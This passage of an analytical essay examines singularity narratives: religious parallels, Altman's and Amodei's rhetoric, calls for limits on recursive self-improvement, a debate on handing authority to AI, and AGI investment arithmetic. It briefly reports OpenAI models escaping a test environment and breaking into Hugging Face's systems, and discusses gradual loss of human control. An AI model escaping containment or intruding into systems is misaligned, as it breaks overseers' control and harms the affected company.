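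The comparison with conspiracy theories is misleading in other respects. Conspiracy theorists normally claim that powerful people are secretly doing something and hiding the evidence. AI companies announce their aim publicly, and anyone can try their products and see that they do things earlier ones could not. Skeptics can be just as flexible, since they can decide after each success that the task never needed real intelligence.

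### The appeal of expecting little change

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing noticed the appeal of the opposite story, that machines cannot think. He described a "heads in the sand" objection, which holds that the consequences of thinking machines would be dreadful, so we should hope they are impossible. He suspected that this view was especially common among intellectuals, who value thinking more than other people do and have more to lose if machines can do it. He did not think the argument needed refuting and suggested that consolation would be more appropriate.

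Disbelief also confers status. Kermode uses "clerkly scepticism" for the pride that learned people have always taken in resisting popular prophecies. One of his examples is the monk Adso, who argued in 954 that nobody could predict the end of the world. Adso then replaced the popular story with his own, in which the end could not come until a Frankish emperor had reigned over the whole world in peace and laid down his sceptre on the Mount of Olives.

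A forecast that nothing much will change is usually right. If a great transformation happened once a century, someone who predicted an ordinary year every year would be right 99 times out of 100, and wrong only about the year that mattered most. The forecast is also comfortable, because people who accept it don't have to learn a new trade, pass a law or worry about the future.

People tend to underestimate how much they will change. *The End of History Illusion* (2013), a study of more than 19,000 people by Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson, found that people of every age reported that their personalities, values and tastes had changed a good deal over the past ten years, but predicted much smaller changes over the next ten. The study was about people's own lives, so it does not show that they underestimate changes in technology. It does suggest that people have no general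 preference for dramatic endings.

### When appeal is a reason for doubt

Rejecting a belief only because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. A dream is not evidence about molecules, but later experiments confirmed that benzene has a ring.

Thelot comes close to the fallacy in claiming that the resemblance to older apocalypses makes warnings about AI less important for policy and more interesting as a sign of ancient anxieties. The same reasoning could have been applied in 1974, when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases from spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer. Their story fits the six steps quite well, with a polluted world, a prophecy, a growing hole over Antarctica, a threat to life, a rescue by treaty in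 1987 and a slow recovery. They were right, and ignoring them because they sounded like the Book of Revelation would have been a serious mistake. Thelot also asks whether anyone but the rich would benefit from a technological paradise, which deserves an answer wherever the idea of the paradise came from.

Geraci argues more carefully in the 2018 essay *Engineering Prophecies* that the religious parallels cast doubt on transcendent machines because no apocalyptic vision has ever come true. Appealing to a track record is legitimate, but the result depends on which record one chooses. Medieval prophets had no measurements, while Geraci grants that progress in computing can be measured. The record also could not include a correct prediction of human extinction, since nobody would have survived to write it down.

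Geraci added that Moravec's vision looked little closer in 2018 than it had in the 1980s. Since then, its two parts have progressed unequally. AI systems now finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but nobody has uploaded a human mind. Judging the whole vision by its resemblance to a religion would have obscured this difference.

Critics who compare belief in the singularity to religion often call it the "rapture of the nerds", a phrase that goes back to a joke in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998). The philosopher David Chalmers showed how a believer can respond in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He regretted that the idea's speculative flavour had put academics off, and restated it as an argument with three premises: people will build AI as intelligent as they are, that AI will lead to something more intelligent, and that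 in turn will lead to something far more intelligent still. He allowed centuries for the first step and made all three premises conditional on no disaster or deliberate decision getting in the way. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise, and the resemblance to the Rapture doesn't show that any of the premises is false.

Chalmers was open about the attraction. Near the end of his paper, he jokes that by writing about uploading he may encourage some future intelligence to reconstruct him, if only to prove him wrong. This attraction doesn't weaken his premises, which are also more modest than most versions of the story. His argument applies only if nobody decides to stop, so it doesn't claim that the outcome is inevitable.

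Yudkowsky, a writer in the rationalist movement that grew up around LessWrong, argued in *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence* (2007) that flying-saucer cults are no evidence against aliens, because such cults would probably exist whether or not aliens did. Another rationalist writer, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, wrote in *Is Everything a Religion?* (2015) that critics have called almost every movement a religion, because most groups of committed people have heroes, rituals and shared hopes.

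A calculation shows how much Yudkowsky's point should change an estimate. Suppose you give a claim a 20 percent chance of being true, then learn that most people who have studied it believe it. You assume the chance of their believing it was 80 percent if it is true and 20 percent if it is false, so your estimate should rise to 50 percent. You then discover that they find the claim very attractive, and you revise those chances to 90 and 80 percent. Your estimate should fall to about 22 percent. The discovery removes nearly all the weight of their opinion, but it does not lower your estimate below the original 20 percent.

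Yudkowsky thinks the origins of a belief sometimes matter. In *The Genetic Fallacy* (2008), he wrote that people who learn that a source is unreliable should re-examine everything they took from it and be very suspicious if they find that all of it is still right. Anyone who first expected a singularity because of Kurzweil's law of history, and now expects it at about the same date for entirely different reasons, should take this advice seriously.

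A claim's appeal is a fair reason to ask for more evidence when the claim depends on the judgement of people who find it appealing. A survey of expected dates for the singularity has this problem if it mostly reaches enthusiasts. Forecasts also need more evidence when they include welcome details that the data do not require, such as the return of the dead, or when the date keeps moving and nobody will name a result that would change their mind. Skeptics should face the same demand if their income or self-respect depends on AI remaining limited. A measured trend needs less of a discount because people can check the figures whether they dread the singularity or long for it, but enthusiasm can still influence which tasks testers choose and how far into the future people extend the trend.

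## How do AI company leaders tell the story?

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, are trying to build the machines they describe, whereas Vinge and Kurzweil wrote mostly about machines that other people would build. Altman's and Amodei's forecasts are therefore partly plans. In autumn 2024 both published essays about the future on their personal websites. Altman's *The Intelligence Age* is about a thousand words long and predicts that within a couple of decades people will do things their grandparents would have taken for magic. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* is at least ten times as long and describes what could happen in the five to ten years after "powerful AI", the term he prefers to AGI. He imagines cures for most diseases, lifespans of 150 years and very fast economic growth in poor countries.

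In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) compares the two essays line by line. He argues that they share four rhetorical moves, and that the two companies' position explains this better than either man's personality.

### Imaginaries and vanguards

Barkett's title refers to the *sociotechnical imaginary*, a shared vision, backed by institutions and performed in public, of a desirable future that a technology is supposed to make possible. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim developed the idea in 2009 by comparing nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. The American government promoted reactors as "Atoms for Peace", while South Korea's leaders made nuclear energy part of a plan to turn a poor country into a developed one. Unlike a forecast, an imaginary includes a view of how people ought to live. When enough institutions act on it, people stop noticing its assumptions and stop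 discussing other possible futures.

A *vanguard vision* comes earlier than an imaginary. The sociologist Stephen Hilgartner uses the term for a future that a small group close to a new technology announces before the wider public has accepted it. Barkett applies both terms to the essays, but he concedes that he has no evidence of how readers responded and can only call the essays an imaginary in formation, so "vanguard vision" is the safer description.

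His underlying worry is accountability. A democratic government that promotes a vision of nuclear power has to face voters, who can reject it. OpenAI and Anthropic answer mainly to their investors, yet they know more about the most advanced AI than almost anyone who might challenge their account of it.

### Four moves

Barkett calls the first move self-exemption, in which a writer criticises people who talk like prophets and then talks like one. Amodei says he usually avoids describing AI's benefits because it can look like propaganda, and that he is put off by leaders who sound "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He then predicts that most diseases will be defeated. Barkett thinks the disclaimer makes the predictions more persuasive, because readers assume that someone who has noticed the danger of grandiosity must have avoided it.

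Only Amodei clearly makes the first move, and the evidence that Altman makes it in his essay is weak. Barkett relies on a sentence in which Altman admits that AI brings "very complex and extremely high-stakes challenges", but Altman does not use that admission to distance himself from prophets or salesmen.

The second is to present AI's arrival as the natural next stage of history. Altman lists the Stone Age, the Agricultural Age and the Industrial Age, and adds that "the path to the Intelligence Age is paved with compute, energy, and human will". Barkett objects that a path implies a destination that existed before anyone chose to walk to it. He similarly objects that Altman's three-word summary, "deep learning worked", makes years of expensive bets sound like a fact of nature.

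Both quotations are less damning in full. "Human will" refers to choice, and right after his three-word summary Altman gives a longer one, which ends "and we dedicated increasing resources to it". Barkett would find better support in a line he does not discuss, where Altman writes that superintelligence may be "a few thousand days" away and that, even if it takes longer, "I'm confident we'll get there". Two to three thousand days from September 2024 is between 2030 and 2032. Altman names no obstacle or decision that could prevent superintelligence.

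Barkett quotes Amodei writing, near the end of his essay, about where humanity was heading, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". But that passage is about humanity moving toward democracy and the rule of law, which AI only speeds up. Amodei's claim that AI's development is inevitable comes near the beginning, where he writes that its basic development "seems inevitable (unless the risks derail everything)" because powerful market forces drive it. This is the economic argument for inevitability, and it allows for disaster but not for a decision to stop. He immediately adds that the risks "are not predetermined", so in his account people can choose how safely AI arrives but have little say in whether it does.

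The third move is to absorb a risk by admitting it and then explaining why things will turn out well anyway. Altman expects AI to change the labour market, but writes, "I have no fear that we'll run out of things to do". He points out that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter. Barkett's description fits this passage well, since Altman makes the comparison without saying what happens to the lamplighters.

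Amodei fits the pattern less well. Barkett emphasises his phrase "eternal 1991", which describes a world where democracies keep the advantage they had when the Cold War ended, and reads it as a promise of permanent victory. In the essay, Amodei says only that a strategy of cooperation among democracies "could optimistically lead to" such a world, and warns that it would be very difficult. A few paragraphs earlier, he calls the triumph of liberal democracy "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". He also sees no strong reason to think AI will inherently favour democracy.

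Finally, both men imply that their companies are indispensable. Neither discusses competitors, revenue or investors, and both use "we" in ways that can mean humanity or the company. According to Barkett, the companies "need only describe a future that cannot be reached without them". Altman comes close to asking for resources directly. Heise's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"* reports his warning that if computing power stays scarce, countries may fight wars over AI and it may become a tool for the rich. His remedy is more chips and energy, which OpenAI badly needed.

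Amodei's essay gives companies like his a large role, although he names Anthropic only a few times and writes that it is "dangerous to view companies as unilaterally shaping the world". He wants democracies to secure the supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly and keep rivals from catching up, and an American AI company would be essential to that plan.

### Does the reading hold up?

Barkett argues that a writer's caution is real only if it narrows the claims that follow, which is a good test, and he thinks Amodei fails it. But Amodei lists five limits on what intelligence can speed up, and some of them do affect his numbers. The five limits are the speed of the physical world, missing data, problems too complex or chaotic to predict, human institutions, and the laws of physics. Cells grow at their own pace, for example, and many experiments cannot begin until earlier ones have finished.

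Because of these limits, Amodei rejects what he calls "the Singularity", in which the world changes within seconds or days. He guesses that powerful AI would speed up progress in biology about tenfold, fitting 50 to 100 years of it into five to ten. He is also open to a thousand years of progress in that time, but very skeptical of a hundred years in a single year, even though a thousand years in ten averages a hundred per year. He explains that experiments involve a delay that nobody can remove, but huge numbers of them can run at once, so little would arrive in the first year and a great deal might arrive together later.

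The limits narrow the forecast but still leave an enormous range. Progress ten times faster would mean a very good decade for medicine, while progress a hundred or more times faster would mean a world that nobody can picture. Barkett is right that such numbers can look more calculated than they are, and Amodei himself calls his estimates guesses.

Amodei also keeps a version of endpoint framing. His five-to-ten-year period starts at a threshold, when AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. People could check much of this list, though they could argue about "most relevant fields". He thought this AI might arrive as early as 2026. In a footnote he adds that AI will probably help build better AI, but with smaller effects than readers might imagine, because the other limits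 would still apply.

The links between Altman and Amodei are a bigger problem for the comparison than any single quotation. Barkett reasons that competitors have a motive to sound different, so if two of them sound alike, something about their position must be the cause. He allows that imitation could explain part of the similarity, but he still concludes that the companies arrived at the same structure "independently". Amodei worked at OpenAI before leaving with several colleagues to found Anthropic, and he published his essay weeks after Altman's. Two men who spent years at the same company, watching the same experiments succeed, could easily tell similar stories without any pressure from their later jobs. Barkett suggests studying Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI next, which would help to separate these explanations.

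In January 2026, Amodei published a sequel that put the dangers first. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he wrote it to jar people who underestimate what could go wrong, though he remained optimistic that humanity would get through. Even if his position compels him to write about utopia, it evidently doesn't stop him from writing at length about catastrophe.

Not all of Altman's readers are persuaded. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) reports that a later essay by Altman had nearly 600,000 readers. Its writer was one of them, and thought Altman's statements often read like a teenager's first science-fiction novel.

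### Belief and salesmanship

A simpler explanation for the essays is that both men believe what they wrote. The best evidence comes from Amodei's colleague Jack Clark, a former technology journalist who helped to found Anthropic. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) describes how he came to expect extremely powerful AI. He says he is "wired for skepticism" but changed his mind over a decade in which more computing power kept producing new abilities. He recalls phoning Amodei early in the morning or late at night to say, "I am worried that you continue to be right."

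Clark points out that AI companies are betting money on the forecast, having spent tens of billions of dollars on training infrastructure in 2025 and expecting to spend hundreds of billions the next year. The spending is weaker evidence that company leaders believe the forecast than it sounds, because much of the money comes from outside investors, and a founder can become rich before anyone knows whether the forecast was right. Clark's statement that he is "deeply afraid" is more convincing, because someone selling a product has little reason to tell an audience that he fears it, although calling a product frightening can also make it sound powerful.

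The other explanation is that the essays are written for investors. When Altman published *The Intelligence Age*, OpenAI was raising more than $6 billion. The technology writer M.G. Siegler, in *An AI Call to Arms*, wondered whether Altman meant to help close the round or to get ahead of the backlash against it. He also considered whether the essay was tied to OpenAI's recent launch of a new model, or whether Altman just had some free time. The timing is suggestive, but OpenAI raises money so often that almost any essay would appear close to a funding round.

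Barkett accepts that the essays are partly signals to investors. He thinks this explanation leaves out how they also help to create a role for their writers, as private individuals with authority over humanity's technological future. This is plausible, but he would need evidence from readers to show it. Sincere belief and salesmanship also combine easily, since someone who expects superintelligence within ten years has an excellent reason to raise as much money as possible. The essays alone cannot show which motive came first.

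### Past it, in it, or on the eve of it

In 2024, Altman did not use the word "singularity" for his forecast. Over the next two years he used it repeatedly, and he kept changing his account of when it happens.

| Date | Altman's words | Taken literally |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | "past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" | Nobody can turn back. |
| July 2026 | "in the singularity" | It has arrived. |
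| 6 December 2026 | "on the eve of the singularity" | It has not arrived yet. |

The first phrase comes from the opening of his essay *The Gentle Singularity*. Nothing can escape from beyond a black hole's event horizon, so the image implies inevitability without Altman having to argue for it. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, took him to mean that AI had begun to improve itself. Altman stressed that life still felt normal, with few robots in the streets and people still dying of disease. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objected to the word "gentle". He thought Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine, when by default it would not be.

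Altman said on a podcast in July 2026 that we were "in the singularity", days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) quotes him saying, "I've been waiting for this my whole life", and predicting that it would be hugely positive. Fortune (2026) reported that, for the first time in more than a decade, he was thinking about what would come after superintelligence.

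In *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, the business scholars Riemer and Peter (2026) replied that Altman was wrong. As they read Vinge, a singularity requires machines that improve themselves. They argue that a language model cannot do this because its internal settings are fixed once training ends, and that the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from the break-in. They also deny that intelligence is a single scale on which machines could overtake people.

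Riemer and Peter's argument about fixed settings doesn't apply to the usual version of the idea. Good's ultraintelligent machine designs a better machine and need not change itself. Their point that people still start and direct each round of training is stronger. But they are too confident that "singularity" has "a precise meaning", since Vinge listed routes to it that involved no self-improving machine.

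Altman's December remark makes the lack of a definition obvious. Models improved between July and December, so the technology cannot explain why he went from saying we were in the singularity to saying we were waiting for it. He may have meant different things, since in July he seemed to mean that progress was already extraordinary, while in December he was talking about coming models that, with enough computing power, could invent previously impossible things, perhaps even space elevators. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called the order unpredictable but said "the trend seems certain at this point".

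Journalists had to define the singularity themselves, and their definitions differed. ABC News described a threshold at which AI can improve itself. Stanciuc described change too fast for people to follow. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, described AI that escapes human control and comprehension, and noted that nobody has agreed on a measurable threshold. AI could meet one of these definitions years before another. Without an agreed test, no event could have shown that Altman was wrong in July or in December, and he can announce the singularity again at any time.

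### Altman asks for limits

In the December interview, Altman also asked for shared limits on how fast and how far AI can improve itself. His confidence that a company could start "full RSI" (complete recursive self-improvement) without anything going wrong for people was "not super-high". He called himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist" and said he regretted reaching this conclusion.

A week earlier, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had made the case in writing. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people, and says "we must make deliberate choices about the kind of world we want to build". Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly well-intentioned system if it were far beyond human understanding. Under their proposal, companies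 would have to show that their safeguards worked before each step up in capability. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their strongest sentence, which says they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control of its future.

That sentence contradicts any strict claim of inevitability, because a company can prefer never to build something only if not building it is possible. Altman's position is now closer to a conditional forecast that the trend will continue unless companies and governments agree to restrain it. He mostly treats the choice as one of pace. OpenAI still calls it imperative to build smarter AI, and Altman told his interviewers that the limit need not last forever, because people will get smarter too.

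Amodei had published a plan for a coordinated slowdown in September. Huamani (2026) reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that it would give outside evaluators the same continuing access to AI companies as employees, including badges and laptops, and would eventually involve China. Days before, Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) had reported a similar appeal from OpenAI in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*. These proposals count against Barkett's claim that the leaders' story leaves out slower futures. It may have done so in 2024, but by the end of 2026 both men were describing such futures. The proposals have so far required little of them, because a company that asks for common limits can keep going until its rivals agree.

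### Should people hand decisions to AI?

In November the leaders argued in public about what should happen once superintelligence exists. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They argue, much like proponents of self-driving cars, that if AI makes fewer fatal mistakes than people do, insisting on human control will lead to more deaths. Mills also described an old Anthropic slide, made public in a lawsuit, about an imagined "utopia ruled by god in a box".

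Other leaders had been attacking this idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future", and called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, told Mills that the expectation of a handover was "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", though not everyone who expected one was pleased about it.

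Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that AI should answer to legitimate democratic processes and that people should not give up self-determination for efficiency or security. His main objection, according to Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, was that Axios had confused letting AI govern society with letting it finish a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", because they talked about human control while building much the same products. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*. Axios stood by its report.

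Amodei's earlier statements support parts of both accounts. Mills quotes him as saying in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives or safety are at stake, but also that there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. She also cites a passage in *Machines of Loving Grace* about an economy in which AI systems distribute resources to people, which is one of several possibilities that he says have "tons of possible problems". In the same essay, he writes that governments should not turn over their economic policy to an AI, even one that could run it, and that he is not proposing to replace judges. Axios's claim about opinion inside Anthropic is harder to check because it rests on unnamed sources, and Ball works for a competitor.

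The two sides are closer than their language suggests. Altman and Amodei both expect AI to do far more of the world's work, and both say that people should govern. Their distinction between a task and a decision is clear for a single car or drug, but less clear when AI does most of the analysis in every bank, hospital and ministry, and the people in charge can no longer tell whether its advice is good. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within five to twenty years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore". People could gradually lose control this way by handing over one sensible task after another, even if no one decides to give up control.

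## How does the story shape investment?

Altman and Amodei need other people's money to build what they describe. When investors believe them, the money buys chips and pays researchers, the next model is better, and the story becomes easier to believe. This can happen whether or not AI is heading for a singularity, so heavy investment is weak evidence that the story is true. A plainer explanation for the spending is that customers are buying what AI companies sell.

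### From promise to obligation

The *sociology of expectations* studies how promises about a technology attract the money, people and rules that help bring it about. Harro van Lente, who helped found the field, described the process in his 1993 thesis *Promising Technology*. Researchers promise something valuable and funders pay them to pursue it. The promise then becomes an obligation, because the researchers have to show progress. Competitors hear about the funding and start their own projects to avoid falling behind, which makes the original promise look more realistic.

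Moore's law is the standard example of a prediction that shaped investment. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and predicted that it would keep doing so. By the 1990s American chipmakers were publishing a shared roadmap of what each generation of chips had to achieve and by when. The prediction held partly because every company expected its rivals to keep to the schedule and spent what it took to keep up.

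Belief in a technology is not always enough to make it succeed. In 1982 the Japanese government began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year attempt to build computers that could reason. The United States and Britain were alarmed and started their own programmes, including DARPA's effort to build "machines that think". The promise attracted money and competing programmes, as one would expect from van Lente's account, but the machines did not work well enough, and all three countries' programmes had ended by the mid-1990s.

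OpenAI's history follows the same steps, with better technical results. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI said its work "requires a lot of capital for computational power" and agreed to license technology to Microsoft in return. Microsoft has since become a rival as well as an investor. *Microsoft's AI Chief Insists He's Not Posting Thirst Traps on Main* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that the company now wants to reach superintelligence on its own. The extra computing power did produce better models, which confirms that bigger budgets buy better AI, but not that AI will reach a decisive endpoint.

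In *Imagined Futures* (2016), the sociologist Jens Beckert explains why investors act on promises they cannot check. He argues that people cannot calculate reliable odds for an open future, so they rely on "fictional expectations", stories about the future that they act on as if they were true. By "fictional" he does not mean false. A baker who borrows money to open a shop relies on a story about customers it does not have yet. Beckert's idea therefore applies to nearly all investment and does not by itself show that AI investors are unusually credulous.

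Markets may even react to stories that everyone knows are invented. In February 2026 the research firm Citrini published an essay written as if in June 2028, after AI had replaced office workers and consumer spending had collapsed. Share prices fell at about the same time, though nobody has shown that the essay caused the drop. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin, an economist, was not convinced by the essay's economics, because someone must receive the income from everything the economy produces.

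### A bubble that leaves something behind

*Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) models how a promise can help to fulfil itself. In the model, AI does work that people used to do, so income moves from workers to the owners of AI. The owners save more of it, which lowers interest rates and makes it cheaper to maintain a large stock of data centres. The economy can therefore settle in one of two stable states, with either very little AI capital or a great deal. The build-up sustains itself once AI capital passes a threshold between the two.

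In this model, the economy never moves from the low state to the high one if investors value AI correctly. They have to overestimate their returns for a while, which raises share prices and leads companies to build more than accurate forecasts would justify. If the economy passes the threshold before prices fall, it stays in the high state; otherwise it slides back. Caballero writes that speculation "validates a destination, not a price". Investors who buy at the top lose money, while workers earn higher wages but a smaller share of total income.

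Caballero does not estimate where the threshold is, and the numbers behind his graphs are only illustrative. The endpoint he describes is an economy with a lot of AI capital, which need not include superintelligence. AI chips also become outdated within a few years, whereas the tracks from Britain's railway bubble of the 1840s lasted for decades. Companies would have to keep replacing the chips after a crash, when lenders are usually most cautious.

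### Deep hype

Ordinary hype builds up around a product and fades when the product disappoints. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) uses *deep hype* to mean a promise to transform civilisation, set so far in an undefined future that almost nobody can test it now. He argues that AGI promises last because people are unsure what AGI is, what it would be used for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. If a product fails, its promoters can change their answer to any of these questions and keep the larger promise. He contrasts AGI with narrowly defined technologies such as insulin, where a failure is much harder to recover from.

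A promise without a date can also survive among people who reason well. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AGI is achievable by present methods. If the promoters say it will arrive within five years and it doesn't, their claim is false. If they say only that it has a 3 percent chance of arriving in any year, five years of failure should lower the investor's confidence from 50 percent to about 46. That gives the investor almost no reason to sell, and a slightly better product in the meantime can easily restore the lost confidence.

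Several of the people Belsunces Gonçalves discusses did give dates for AGI, which is the weak point in his account. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, estimated in 2011 that there was a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2028. Demis Hassabis, also a co-founder, said in 2025 that it would begin to happen in 2030. Belsunces Gonçalves treats the spread of dates as part of the vagueness, which is fair for the industry as a whole but not for someone like Legg, who named a year and a probability long ago. The lack of a definition of AGI does more than the lack of a date to keep these forecasts from being proved wrong, since a company can always argue about whether AGI has arrived.

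He also studied what AI leaders said, not how investors made decisions, so his account shows how a promise could keep attracting money but not how much of the investment was due to it. When he wrote that AGI had no clear path to profit, AI companies were earning far less than they do now. An investor today can buy shares in a fast-growing software business and treat AGI as a possible bonus.

### The investor's arithmetic

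Venture capital funds invest in young companies and expect most of them to fail. A few enormous successes have to pay for everything else, so the funds have a strong reason to prefer founders who describe one. Suppose the company that first builds superintelligence would be worth $20 trillion. A 1 percent chance of being that company is worth $200 billion on average, and a 0.1 percent chance is worth $20 billion. Nobody can tell a 1 percent chance from a 0.1 percent chance by looking at a start-up, but both figures are large enough to justify a billion-dollar investment. Investors can therefore decide to invest based on the assumed value of success, before anyone examines the technology.

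More careful arithmetic gives a much smaller number. If the payoff is 15 years away and the investor wants a return of 10 percent a year, the $200 billion is worth about $48 billion today. If four equally successful companies share the market, that falls to $12 billion. Companies also sell new shares as they grow, and if this halves the original investors' stake, $6 billion is left. Governments might tax or take over a company worth $20 trillion, which would lower the figure further. And if only one company can win, the chances of all the companies cannot total more than 100 percent, so a hundred start-ups cannot each have a 5 percent chance.

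The calculation also leaves out harm to other people. An investor can lose no more than the original stake, even if the company causes a catastrophe that kills people who never invested. An investment can therefore make sense for the investor and still be a terrible bet for society as a whole.

SpaceX shows how large the assumed market for AI can get. The rocket company bought Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026 and filed to sell shares to the public. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026) reports that the filing put SpaceX's total addressable market at $28.5 trillion, with AI accounting for 93 percent of it. The AI part alone is more than four fifths the size of the American economy. The Oman Observer quotes the filing as calling the $28.5 trillion market "the largest actionable total addressable market in human history", and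 explains that such a figure is the revenue a company would have if it captured an entire market, not a forecast.

The business behind these numbers was much smaller. According to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026), the unit containing xAI and the social network X had revenue of $818 million in the first quarter of 2026. Winning 1 percent of the AI market described in the filing would bring in $265 billion a year, about 80 times the unit's annualized revenue. SpaceX lost $4.9 billion in 2025 on revenue of $18.7 billion, most of it from satellite internet, and sought a valuation of $1.75 trillion. Some of that valuation reflects hopes for rockets and satellites, so it doesn't measure belief in AI alone.

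### The endpoint in contracts and share offerings

OpenAI once put the endpoint into its terms for investors. When it created a profit-making arm in 2019, it capped the return for its first investors at 100 times their money, a limit that matters only if such a return is possible in the investor's view. By 2023 it was warning on its website that investors would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". The warning gave OpenAI some protection against disappointed investors, but it was also a sign of how large the gains might be. Investors kept putting money in, so they presumably either doubted the warning or expected to profit before it came true. OpenAI has since replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares.

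OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft went further and gave AGI a legal consequence. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause from 2019 to its end. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter is far too vague to decide when a contract worth billions should end, and the companies' 2023 agreement instead used a test of $100 billion in profits. *The Information* later reported that this was the maximum owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, so for legal purposes OpenAI would achieve AGI when it could pay them back.

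In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure again. OpenAI could still declare that it had reached AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to agree. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel confirmed AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition and the process had not changed.

Two months later they abandoned the arrangement. In *The next phase of the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with it through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft also keeps its licence to OpenAI's models through 2032, but other companies can now license them too. Willison and The Decoder concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied.

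Belsunces Gonçalves argues that vagueness helps the people who promote AGI, but here it created a problem for them. A shareholder can accept an undefined promise and sell if confidence fades, but a company that depends on a licence needs to know when it ends, so Microsoft and OpenAI replaced the endpoint with calendar dates. Their decision does not show that either company stopped expecting AGI. Microsoft would have had good reason to want a licence that lasted until 2032 even if it thought OpenAI would build AGI in 2028.

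Anthropic filed a confidential draft prospectus on 1 June, its first formal step towards selling shares to the public (Garfinkle, 2026, *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*). Investors had recently valued the company at $965 billion. No public version had appeared by 6 September, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), so the public could not yet read how Anthropic describes superintelligence to shareholders. A prospectus must list the business's risks, and one of Anthropic's own researchers had recently put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10 percent. In Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*, journalists imagined how lawyers might word that risk, starting with a warning that there is no guarantee the company's products will not cause civilisation to collapse.

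### What interest rates show

Private investors may believe the story because they have met the founders or fear missing out. Bond markets offer a broader test, since people who trade government debt have no special reason to favor AI companies. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that long-term interest rates would be high if markets expected AI to transform the world soon. People have less reason to save if they expect to become much richer or to die soon, and when fewer savings are available, borrowers have to pay higher interest.

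A standard formula for this is *r* = *δ* + *γg* + *h*. Here *r* is the real (after-inflation) interest rate, *δ* (delta) is people's impatience and *g* is the growth of consumption. *γ* (gamma) measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer, and *h* is the yearly chance of extinction. If *δ* is 1 percent, *γ* is 1, growth is 2 percent and there is no extinction risk, the interest rate is 3 percent. If growth rose to 30 percent, the rate would be 31 percent.

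On 31 March 2026 the real interest rate on 30-year American government debt was 2.75 percent. Halperin told the Mercatus Center that this was the highest in 20 to 25 years but within the normal historical range. He concluded that markets do not confidently expect growth of 30 percent a year within the next decade or two. Chow and colleagues had pointed out in their original version of the argument that such low rates could mean either that transformative AI is a long way off or that markets are badly underestimating it.

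The test can rule out that investors are confident of a jump in growth, but it can't easily detect whether they see a small chance of one. Suppose growth might stay at 2 percent for ten years and then jump to 30 percent for twenty. An inflation-adjusted bond that pays one dollar in 30 years is worth about 41 cents today if the jump never comes. If the jump is certain, the bond is worth almost nothing, because people will be nearly 500 times richer and will hardly notice another dollar. With a 10 percent chance of the jump, the bond is worth about 37 cents, which corresponds to an interest rate of 3.35 percent. The table compares these rates with the expected value of a $20 trillion prize at the same odds.

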